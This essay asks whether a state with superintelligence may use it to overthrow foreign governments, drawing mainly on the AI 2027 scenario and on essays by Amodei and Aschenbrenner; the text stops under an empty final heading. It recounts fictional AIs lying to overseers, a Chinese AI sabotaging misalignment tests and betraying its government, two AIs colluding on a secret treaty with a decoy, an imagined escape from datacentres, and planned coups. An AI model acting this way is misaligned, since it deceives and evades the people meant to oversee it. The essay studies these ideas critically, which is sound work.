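# May a state that holds superintelligence use it to bring about regime change abroad?

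## How does superintelligence overthrow a government in AI 2027?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A state that built it well before its rivals might gain powers over them that no state has today. One such power is regime change, which means replacing another country's system of government. States have attempted this for centuries with armies, money and secret services, often with heavy losses. An AI that plans better than any general and persuades better than any politician might manage it quickly and perhaps without killing anyone. Whether a state would be right to use superintelligence this way depends a good deal on how the operation would be carried out. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives one of the few detailed descriptions of such an operation.

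AI 2027 is easier to understand with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as the "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes that definition and specifies that the holder has an effective countermeasure against every move its opponents could make. Both versions describe an ability, so a state could have the advantage and still leave its neighbours alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that any nation racing to superintelligence probably has this advantage in mind as the end state. It lists as an open research question whether such a nation could win and use the advantage without violence, for instance through super-persuasion.

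The other term is singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom likewise wrote that a singleton could let many human wills shape the future together or be captured by narrow interests. He worried that if a singleton were bad, no rival state could overtake it and no freer country would exist as a model for reformers. He also warned that an attempt by one nation to create a singleton by force, while others still had significant power, would have serious drawbacks and risks.

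*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about two fictional AI companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, with DeepCent a few months behind. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research, and staff find evidence that it has been lying to them. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues anyway, and in 2030 an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, written afterwards as a more hopeful alternative, the Chinese government is overthrown.

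### From a slowdown to "We win, they lose"

The Oversight Committee, the executives and officials in charge of OpenBrain's AI, votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, partly out of fear and partly because the public is furious. Staff lock the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then question isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English so that overseers can catch it plotting. But Safer-1 speeds up AI research only twentyfold, compared with the seventyfold Agent-4 could have achieved, and DeepCent catches up.

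The President recovers the lead through the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national security. He uses it to effectively close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing US firms and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times its Chinese rival's share. In return for their cooperation, the heads of the absorbed firms get a place in the new structure. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole Committee must approve any change to the Spec, the written goals and rules on which OpenBrain trains its models. Each member can also read the logs of the others' dealings with the AI, which is meant to stop any of them from using it to plot against the rest.

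Beijing is worried by America's fivefold advantage, and in December 2027 it wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one. Neither government trusts the technical checks enough to sign an agreement, and Washington tightens its export controls. Meanwhile, the two countries hack each other. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

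That month OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. With a state's resources behind it, it could run campaigns of mass influence better than the CIA's. Officials ask it what to do, and it describes three strategies. The United States could keep its AI contained, in which case China overtakes it. The country could instead race to build enough of an advantage to crush China militarily or to "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot", at the risk that China sees this coming and starts a war, possibly a nuclear one. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to handle AI carefully. The President consults his advisers and the Committee and chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which AI 2027 takes from the investor Marc Andreessen. He has only a thin argument for this choice,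 that China might not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

The President's choice matters more for the ethics of the story than the coup two years later. The American aim is to win, and he picks an option that already includes destroying the rival from within, although a compromise is available. Nobody has attacked the United States, and there is no massacre in China to stop.

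### The bargain of July 2028

By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, and China has DeepCent-2 soon after. Safer-4 is aligned, meaning it has the goals its makers tried to give it, but DeepCent-2 is not. Chinese leaders had suspected a problem with their earlier model, but they could not slow down without falling further behind, so they settled for a quick alignment method that looked good to everyone involved.

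At a summit in June, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they are allowed to examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and decline. They agree to have older Chinese models build and run tests that Safer-4 designed, and the tests show no sign of misalignment. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security across the Chinese datacentres. The talks get no further. The warning is true, but the Chinese government can check it only through systems that DeepCent-2 already controls.

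In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its masters' knowledge. It makes its offer in a form it could easily deny, such as euphemisms planted in public documents. It admits that it cares nothing for China. It wants power, computing resources and interesting research tasks forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an obstacle. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment succeeded and that it will one day help Americans and their allies colonize the universe. The two then divide the resources in space by something like a game-theoretic calculation. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of these resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so if Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install what AI 2027 calls a US puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in exchange for an extra few percent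 of the resources in space.

Neither AI trusts the other, so to make the bargain binding they agree to design a third AI together, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will replace their old chips with the new ones at the same pace, and inspectors will confirm the progress. They don't have to replace every chip, because once most of the computing power on both sides runs Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat Consensus-1 within its own infrastructure. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that building the treaty's enforcer will be easy once alignment is solved, because people who can align a superintelligence to a Spec can align one to a treaty. They consider replacing the chips harder, because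 each side must be able to see that the other is carrying it out.

No government would install such chips to bring about its own overthrow, so the AIs write a second treaty as a decoy, which promises peace on terms that both countries like. The same machinery enforces both the decoy and the real bargain. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House.

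The President knows that the peace deal contains terms for ending China's political system, but Beijing and the American public see only the decoy. Americans greet it with relief, which helps the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, to a five-point lead before the November election. When voters ask who controls the AI, he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but he answers that Congress would be too slow. He wins easily, and the voters who elect him don't know the deal's real terms.

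### The coup of 2030

AI 2027 describes the overthrow in only a few sentences. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. The protests grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning the coup for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and conflicts elsewhere die down or end in America's favour. Countries then join a highly federalised world government that carries United Nations branding but that the United States obviously controls.

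AI 2027 never shows anyone ordering the coup. Safer-4's honest report means that the White House knew in July 2028 that the overthrow was an option with drawbacks, but no scene shows the President or the Committee approving it, or anyone asking what people in China want. The protests might be genuine anger that the AIs merely protect, or the AIs might have stirred them up. The description of the coup as "magnificently orchestrated" suggests at least some steering. AI 2027 also doesn't explain how the puppet state in the bargain fits with the elections of 2030. A vote can be free and fair and still take place under a foreign power that will accept only some results, and the story doesn't say whether that is true of the 2030 vote.

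The world of 2030 looks like Bostrom's singleton, though it is less clear who holds the highest authority. The United States controls the world government, but DeepCent-2 still owns its share of space, and Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any order from Washington. On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, the highest agency might be Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty.

### What has to go right

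The plot depends on four things, one of which is that the American AI, Safer-4, obeys. Safer-4 could instead have struck the same bargain for itself and told the White House whatever it liked. OpenBrain's staff can't independently rule this out, because AIs wrote most of the safety case and most of the tests. The human researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late.

The coup in China also depends on a Chinese AI that betrays its makers, and it depends on this more than on the American lead. If DeepCent had aligned its AI successfully, the Party would have had a loyal superintelligence guarding it, and Washington would again have faced the choice Safer-3 described between a dangerous race and a compromise. The betrayal also explains why the coup is bloodless, since a government can't put down a protest when its security forces run on an AI that has already sold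 it out. The Chinese case is therefore a poor guide to the "other countries" where similar events occur. Most of them have no superintelligence of their own to defect, and AI 2027 gives no mechanism for their revolutions.

The plot also needs the lead in computing power, because the terms of the bargain depend on relative strength. A fivefold lead is large in an industrial race, but it may fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi argues that many problems grow so fast in difficulty that extra computing power brings only logarithmic returns, and that an agent would need orders of magnitude more of it than any rival to be sure of not being outsmarted. In February 2028 the two sides are close, with Safer-3 speeding up research 200-fold and its Chinese counterpart 150-fold. By Takahashi's standard, the United States lacks the power to topple the Chinese government until DeepCent-2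 changes sides.

Finally, the secret has to hold from the summer of 2028 until about 2030. China had been making vague nuclear threats and preparing to invade Taiwan before the treaty eased tensions. A convincing leak before all the chips had been replaced would have given its leaders a strong reason to fight while they still could. The people who could leak the secret include the White House and perhaps the whole Committee, whose members distrust one another enough to read each other's logs.

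Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the slowdown ending much less believable than the race ending. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that it wasn't meant to be realistic, and he doesn't object to hopeful scenarios if they are labelled as such. Most of his doubts concern the early steps. He suggests that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* itself and escaped its datacentres as a precaution against the vote that shuts it down. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since both are used to leading humans and would try to improve oversight when the problem requires a different kind of mind. He thinks that if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake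 it. He also expects the leading labs to stay close in capability, and he wouldn't be surprised if China were level or even ahead by August 2027. He considers the fair election wishful too, because he expects Trump to seek a third term and to use the AI to get it.

If Harms is right about Agent-4's escape, there is no obedient American AI, and if he is right about the labs, there may be no large American lead. The scenario would then lose two of the four conditions it depends on. He largely accepts the bargain, though, and in discussing the race ending he agrees that superintelligences could probably design a joint successor that divides resources between them. His criticism makes the scenario less likely, but it leaves open what a government should do if it had a loyal superintelligence and its rival's AI was willing to betray the rival in a deal.

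### The authors' position, and the same AI at home

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in two appendices that they aren't recommending the slowdown ending. They call it their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with luck, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. They concede that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic, and they write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". They do endorse the choice to slow down, but they don't say whether they reject the coup, so a reader can't fairly cite *AI 2027* as an argument for or against overthrowing the Communist Party. Their 2026 "Plan A", which Kokotajlo later discussed on a Lawfare podcast, points away from secret bargains, since it has the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research.

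The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, is more open about the danger to Americans. Its summary gives part of this ending the heading "OpenBrain Committee takeover" and adds that the Committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The summary mentions the deal with the Chinese AI but leaves out the coup. One of its general lessons is that anyone with total control over superintelligent AIs could seize total power, and would then no longer need to listen to the law, the public or even former allies.

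An appendix on who rules the future applies this to the Committee, which in 2028 holds the real power but lets the election run more or less fairly. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last, because intelligence has become so cheap that ordinary people would soon work out who controls the AI and demand that power back. The Committee would then have to either surrender its power or use the AI to subvert democracy. They consider both plausible and don't estimate the probability of either.

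If the Committee yields control to Congress, it probably does so because it is divided. Some members might plot against democracy while others alert Congress or the press. Congress would be helpless against every AI in the government, the economy and the army, but a divided Committee can't commit the AIs fully to one side, and some undecided members won't want to defend the less democratic side in public. Congress is a larger group than the Committee and more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders, and power might then spread from Congress back to the public.

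The Committee might hold on to power for familiar reasons. Some members have no scruples about doing so. Others did illegal or unethical things on the way up and fear that superintelligent investigators would find out if power were more widely shared. Superintelligence would make it newly easy to act on these motives, because the AI could offer plans with an extremely low risk of failure, including non-violent ones. AI 2027 compares such a takeover at home to the bloodless coup the AI could orchestrate in China. The takeover might even look democratic, if the AI could keep public opinion in line with what the Committee wanted. Power won this way could last indefinitely.

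AI 2027 lists safeguards against a coup in another appendix. Developers could train AIs to follow the law, and could test military systems to make sure they won't assist a coup. Many people with their own AIs could also monitor the most dangerous capabilities. These safeguards all protect Americans from other Americans. An AI that refused every order to violate its own country's constitution might still help overthrow another country's government.

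AI 2027 expects that the Committee's members fought out most of their internal struggle in 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen it. By 2030 each member probably knows whether they have a stable grip on power, even if outsiders can't tell. On that timetable, who rules America is already settled when the protests in China begin, but neither the American nor the Chinese public knows the outcome.

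## What is the case for using an AI lead against authoritarian governments?

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the fall of the Communist Party without recommending it, and most proposals for using an AI lead against autocracies are milder. The most modest aim is to deter attack. A coalition could go further by trying to keep its lead over rivals, or by using that lead to press them into accepting terms. It could also help dissidents but leave them to decide whether to bring their government down. The most extreme option is overthrow, in which the outside power brings the government down itself or gives the decisive help.

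### Leadership and terms

In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a US-led coalition to keep its lead in AI, but he proposed no intervention in other countries' politics. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*, quotes the article at length. Altman presented a choice between AI that America and its allies spread around the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to cement their power. He wanted the coalition to improve security, build far more datacentres and power plants, settle rules for exports and foreign investment, and set international norms. He also wrote that anyone who wants a more democratic world needs an AI strategy that will help create it. By the summer of 2026, AI executives were arguing about how freely to share powerful models, and Axios' *AI's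 manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects much more from a lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers over Iraq but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. If AI systems speed up their own improvement, they could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, and the leader might then be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone. He expects that, given a couple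 of years, the leader would be able to find and destroy even a nuclear arsenal.

The argument that a lead of months would be enough depends mostly on the hacking claim, because drones and missile interceptors take time to build however clever their designers are. A state can also defeat an army without replacing the government, as in the Gulf War, after which Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

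Despite its title, Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* proposes a deal with rival governments rather than regime change. Once it is clear that the United States will win the AI race, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a deal "guaranteeing noninterference in their affairs". In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Read plainly, this would leave the Communist Party ruling China. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid a standoff or a desperate last attack, and a government that expects to survive has less reason to attack.

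The guarantee would not cover a rival's AI programme, because the United States would enforce the safety rules. Aschenbrenner also doesn't explain what would make the winner keep its promise once nobody could resist it. And the deal is hard to reconcile with his fear that superintelligence will let dictators rule forever, with robot police who never mutiny and lie detectors that find every dissenter. A promise of non-interference could leave more than a billion people under such a dictatorship. He might accept this on grounds he gives elsewhere in the chapter. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and he hopes the holders of superintelligence will let radically different values flourish.

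### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.

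The coalition would then use its military superiority as a stick and the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot. It would share those benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

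The terms he describes would require an autocrat to stop competing with democracies, but not to hold elections. Political change would come from a separate part of the plan, in which democracies provide information and AI services that autocracies can't block or monitor. Amodei argues that repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from learning how many others share their discontent. He cites Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and wrote about how to break a dictator's hold on people. Amodei suggests that a superhuman AI version of Popović on everyone's phone could help dissidents everywhere. He thinks the coalition would probably need only to counter hostile propaganda and get around censorship, without producing propaganda of its own.

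So Amodei's entente goes one step further than Aschenbrenner's deal, as far as helping dissidents. It would also be harder to persuade autocrats to accept, because they would still face a foreign AI coaching the opposition, whereas under Aschenbrenner's terms they could expect to stay in office.

Others have read Amodei as going further. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* presents the benefits of AI as an inducement to end the competition, after which the same technology defeats censorship and helps democratize autocratic societies. That is close to what he wrote, though he doesn't single out China in this way and expects a long fight that the reformers might lose. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Those words describe the ambitions of some of its supporters but don't appear in Amodei's essay.

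### What changed in 2026

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's dictators are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people will be. Drones, automated surveillance and personalised propaganda would remove that constraint. A balance of power between states wouldn't prevent this, because each state could still repress a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

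He still wants a dominant democratic coalition and a ban on selling chips to China, but offering autocracies a bargain is not among the five defences he lists against these dangers. He adds that democracies should be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This is the most aggressive line in either essay. It could mean sabotaging a hostile cyber unit or undermining a government until it falls. The surrounding sentences are about defending Ukraine and Taiwan, which favours the narrower reading, but he doesn't say where the disruption should stop.

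He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. He mentions an "even stronger version" of this position, in which autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He presents this as a view one could hold and doesn't say how autocracy would end. He doesn't conclude that it justifies regime change, though a reader could take it as a reason for it.

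Amodei is stricter about what democracies do at home. He thinks they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda are red lines, and he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He also wants oversight of autonomous weapons, possibly involving branches of government besides the executive, because a handful of people could otherwise command a drone army. These limits mainly protect a democracy's own citizens. His general rule might also forbid secret mass persuasion in China, since he fears the Chinese government doing the same sort of thing, but he applies the red line on propaganda only at home. Current Affairs objects to dividing governments into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points out that the military he wants to strengthen had just invaded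 a sovereign country.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) takes a milder position than the company's chief executive. It compares a 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which China is nearly level. To reach the first, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and close off Chinese firms' use of foreign datacentres. It also wants more exports of American AI and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

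Anthropic's stated goal is to let democracies get "favorable terms with authoritarian states", which assumes that those states will still exist to negotiate. In its paper, the company hopes for peaceful relations with China and denies that the competition has a finish line. The paper contains no plan for helping dissidents and no new limits on democratic governments. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as articles of faith. This criticism fits the claim that talks with China on AI safety go best when America has a large lead, because the paper gives no example. Amodei's requests in late July 2026 were similarly practical. Axios reported that he wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

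### The argument for overthrow

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, put Amodei and Aschenbrenner among those who would use a decisive lead for diplomatic pressure and not for a disabling strike. That seems right, and neither of them makes the case for overthrow. Still, their premises supply most of it:

1. AI may make autocracy permanent. Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused orders, rivals staged coups or crowds grew too large to suppress, and AI could prevent all of these.
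2. The people living under such a government can't consent to it, because they can neither vote it out nor safely say what they think of it.
3. The usual reason not to intervene is that intervention kills people, and a superintelligence might change the government without killing anyone.

If all this is true, a state that didn't act would be leaving people under permanent tyranny when it could free them with little harm.

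In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) finds evidence for and against the claim that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Two Chinese cities are testing a Lenovo system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Weber imagines such a system barring protesters from public transport and messaging their friends to tell them to shun the protesters. He also cites research finding that governments which rely on digital repression last longer.

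Yet the surveillance failed to prevent the protests of November 2022 against covid lockdowns, which spread across several cities. Two years later, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, apparently for fun. Officials could watch them for weeks but misjudged how popular the rides would become, then abruptly banned them. Weber concludes that the Party must either keep people in charge of security, where one mistake could bring the government down, or depend on AI systems that nobody may fully understand and that could go rogue.

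Weber's examples involve AI far weaker than superintelligence, and a superintelligence might make few of the mistakes he describes. It could still betray the government that relies on it, as happens in AI 2027. So an autocracy becomes close to permanent only if it has a very capable AI that stays loyal, and such a government is also the hardest to overthrow without a war. The governments an outsider could most easily remove are those with the least secure hold on power.

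A defender of overthrow can answer that this is a reason to act early, before the autocracy gets such an AI. But keeping the AI out of its hands might be enough, and export controls are meant to do that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable after one state had won. A state with an overwhelming and growing lead would also have time to see whether the autocracy changes by itself. The argument for acting at once is stronger if AI well short of superintelligence is already enough to hold a population down, but Weber's evidence so far is against that.

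Amodei is right that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does, but it doesn't follow that they would want a foreign power to replace it. The censorship that hides opposition also makes support hard to measure. A superintelligence might find out what people want by reading everyone's private messages, but this is the kind of surveillance Amodei fears. His plan to help dissidents respects consent better, since people choose for themselves whether to act. But he also expects powerful AI to be capable of essentially brainwashing many people, perhaps most. If a foreign government controlled the AI that coached a revolution, it would be hard to check its claim that the people had chosen freely.

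A bloodless coup would remove the most serious objection to most interventions, the deaths they cause, but others would remain. In *Boston Review*, Crawford responds to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by the political scientist Alexander Downes. She distinguishes between whether a policy works, whether it has bad side effects, and whether it is ethical. She notes that Downes shows only that regime change is ineffective, and asks what would follow if someone could make it work. International law forbids a state from coercing another over its political system, even if nobody dies. A bloodless coup can also lead to civil war. Downes reports that more than 40 percent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years.

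### Would democracy follow?

The argument also assumes that something better would replace the old government. Downes and Monten tested this in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), using seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. They tried to account for how interveners choose their targets, which can make intervention look better or worse than it is. Even interveners who sponsored elections and similar reforms had little success in producing democracy unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government. In their policy brief, Downes and Monten report little democratic improvement on average and advise interveners to change institutions instead of just removing a leader.

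West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous successes of regime change imposed from abroad. China would be a mixed case because it is richer than most past targets and has a large ethnic majority, but the mainland has almost no experience of representative government. In AI 2027, a coup leads straight to elections, but the study gives little reason to trust elections alone.

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) is closer to the scenario in method, because it deals mainly with secret operations. She used archives to compile a dataset of American attempts to change governments during the Cold War. Sixty-four of them, between 1947 and 1989, were covert, and they included assassination plots, coups, election interference and aid to dissidents. A review in The Austrian quotes her conclusion that 39 of the 64 failed to replace their targets. In most of the failures, the American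 role didn't stay secret and relations with the target got worse. The other 25 counted as successes because a new government took power, so the number that produced a democracy could be much lower.

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) covers two centuries of regime change and finds that it makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. The book also finds that regime change does not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely, so overthrowing a rival government may not end the rivalry.

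The obvious reply is that humans ran all these operations. In the *Boston Review* essay, Downes blames the failures on several causes, some of which a superintelligence could plausibly remove. Interveners usually know little about local politics, whereas a superintelligence could understand every faction. They lose the will to stay when resistance turns violent, but AI administrators and drones might stay for decades at little cost. An AI could also keep secrets better than the CIA did. It might even overcome poverty, if anything like Amodei's dream of 20 percent annual growth in developing countries came true.

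Other causes are harder to remove. Regime change favours some groups and shuts out others, and those shut out may fight even if they understand exactly what has happened. An AI could perhaps persuade them not to, but it would then be shaping the public opinion that the new democracy is supposed to answer to. Outsiders also can't easily supply experience of self-government. People gain it by running their own affairs and making mistakes, so an AI that prevented every serious mistake would leave them with less of it.

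The intervener's own interests may be the biggest obstacle. Downes notes that interveners often gain more from a pliable dictator than from a democracy. A Hoover Institution article describes more reliable ways to secure friendly policies from another country: supporting a sympathetic autocrat, appointing an acting government, or designing elections that the right party is almost certain to win. It even includes Japan and Germany under the third method, and says the early result there was long single-party rule or weak central authority. The interveners' goals led to these outcomes, and a loyal superintelligence would help interveners achieve such goals more effectively.

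## Who would hold the power afterwards, and by what right?

Downes found that interveners often put their own interests ahead of those of the people they claim to free. That matters more if the intervener has no rivals left. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee holds the power to remove governments, and might later yield it to Congress or keep it. People in China have no say in that decision, and readers who have written about the ending rarely discuss them.

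### How readers judged the ending

Few people have welcomed the fall of the Communist Party in print as a liberation. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, comes closest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares superintelligence to the brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Alexander thinks von Neumann's logic was sound and that Americans held back because they "weren't psychos". He adds that a country with superintelligence might not need to be psychotic to use its advantage, because it could perhaps cause "a bloodless regime change". He is describing a temptation more than recommending a policy, but a bloodless option would remove the scruple that, on his account, stopped the Americans in the 1940s.

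*LessDoom*, a response published the day after the scenario, describes the slowdown ending as a road to "abundance and democracy everywhere". It predicts that most readers will ignore the disclaimers and treat the ending as a policy endorsement. It mainly objects that the ending hides the downside of slowing down, since no version of the story shows a Chinese lab winning. It doesn't mention the coup. Twyman's *The AI Agent Report 2027* reads the scenario as a call both to win the arms race with China and to align AI. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave everyone "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

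Some critics think the plot invites this reading because only the American AI ever turns out to be aligned, so a reader who wants safe AI has to want America to win. This criticism fits the slowdown ending better than the scenario as a whole, since in the race ending the American AI is misaligned too. An American lab as far behind as DeepCent might also have failed in the same way. Still, the critics have found a case that the scenario leaves out, in which China has an AI that is both safe and loyal. Overthrowing the Party would then do nothing to make AI safer, and the argument for it would have to rest on freedom alone.

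Others doubt that the politics would work. The reviewer in *Inference Magazine* calls the President's "We win, they lose" strategy extremely unrealistic, because great powers want a stable balance and would find the loss of deterrence frightening. Harms, in his comments for MIRI, can't see what would hold the American side together. He expects the arrangement to break down because of tension abroad, fears of oligarchy and claims that owning AIs is slavery.

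Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one AI hegemon, make sure it is aligned and have it win the race. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes this worry and shares it. Buterin would rather make everyone harder to attack than rely on a hegemon to hunt down threats. Kokotajlo would too, but thinks this isn't always possible. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they can't give everyone body armour. He wants international coordination to govern advanced AI. He admits that this would be a hegemon in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one, but considers that much less dangerous.

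Kokotajlo doesn't mention that a body built like the Security Council could never vote to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, because China would have a veto. Noah Weinberger, a politics student who replied to him, cited the vetoes as a reason to doubt that a binding AI treaty could pass. The vetoes would also protect every other permanent member from regime change, whether or not its people chose their government.

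By 2026, the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* looked less hopeful. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as an "irreversible concentration of power", and the other ending as human extinction. In the new plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement. They then spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

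### Is the United States fit to be the hegemon?

In early 2026, Robert Wright asked in his newsletter Nonzero whether American dominance through AI would be good even if the race to get there went safely. He accepts for the sake of argument that Chinese dominance would be worrying, but he thinks people should also ask how each country behaves towards others. He judges this by the UN Charter's ban on unprovoked attacks.

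By Wright's count, the United States has a bad record of illegal attacks on other countries. It attacked Iran from the air in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026, and when he wrote it was massing forces for another attack on Iran. He doesn't think Donald Trump is an exception among presidents. His list of earlier violations includes the invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, and the bombing of Serbia in 1999. He leaves out cases that were only arguably illegal, such as the operation in Libya in 2011, which began with a UN mandate to protect civilians and became regime change. China, he says, last launched a military assault on a sovereign state in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and left about a month later. Wright asks whether an extraterrestrial who had watched the planet for fifty years, with no loyalty to either country, would obviously pick China as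 the one that would do more damage if it suddenly controlled the whole planet.

The American half of this record is better evidence than the Chinese half. Several of the American violations date from years when the United States had no equal rival, which is the closest thing in recent history to the position it would hold after winning an AI race. For much of the period China was too weak to invade anyone far away, so its restraint is little evidence of what it would do with superintelligence.

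The best reply to Wright is to compare how the Chinese and American governments treat their own citizens, because a hegemon with superintelligence would have the kind of power over everyone that a government now has over the people inside its borders. The Chinese government uses that power to ban opposition parties, censor the press and jail critics, and it has held very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. American presidents face elections, courts and newspapers that they can't close. The United States does far better on this test. Wright anticipates the reply and says that judging countries by their internal affairs makes it easier to condemn China, which suits AI companies with money to give to think tanks and politicians. That is a reason to be wary of some people who make the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

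A more serious weakness in the reply is that American governments treat Americans well largely because Americans can vote them out and sue them, and people in Iraq or China can do neither. A scene in AI 2027 suggests that under an American world order, a person in Chengdu might be treated more like a citizen of Baghdad in 2003 than a citizen of Ohio. In March 2028, the Committee discusses whether to rewrite the AI's Spec so that it balances everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. Its members mostly try to avoid the question. But Americans can constrain the Committee in ways that people in China can't. Its members agree to give both main American parties the same access to Safer-3 as a campaign adviser, partly because one of them might otherwise blow the whistle, and Congress, the courts and the public would react badly.

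### How long would it stay a democracy?

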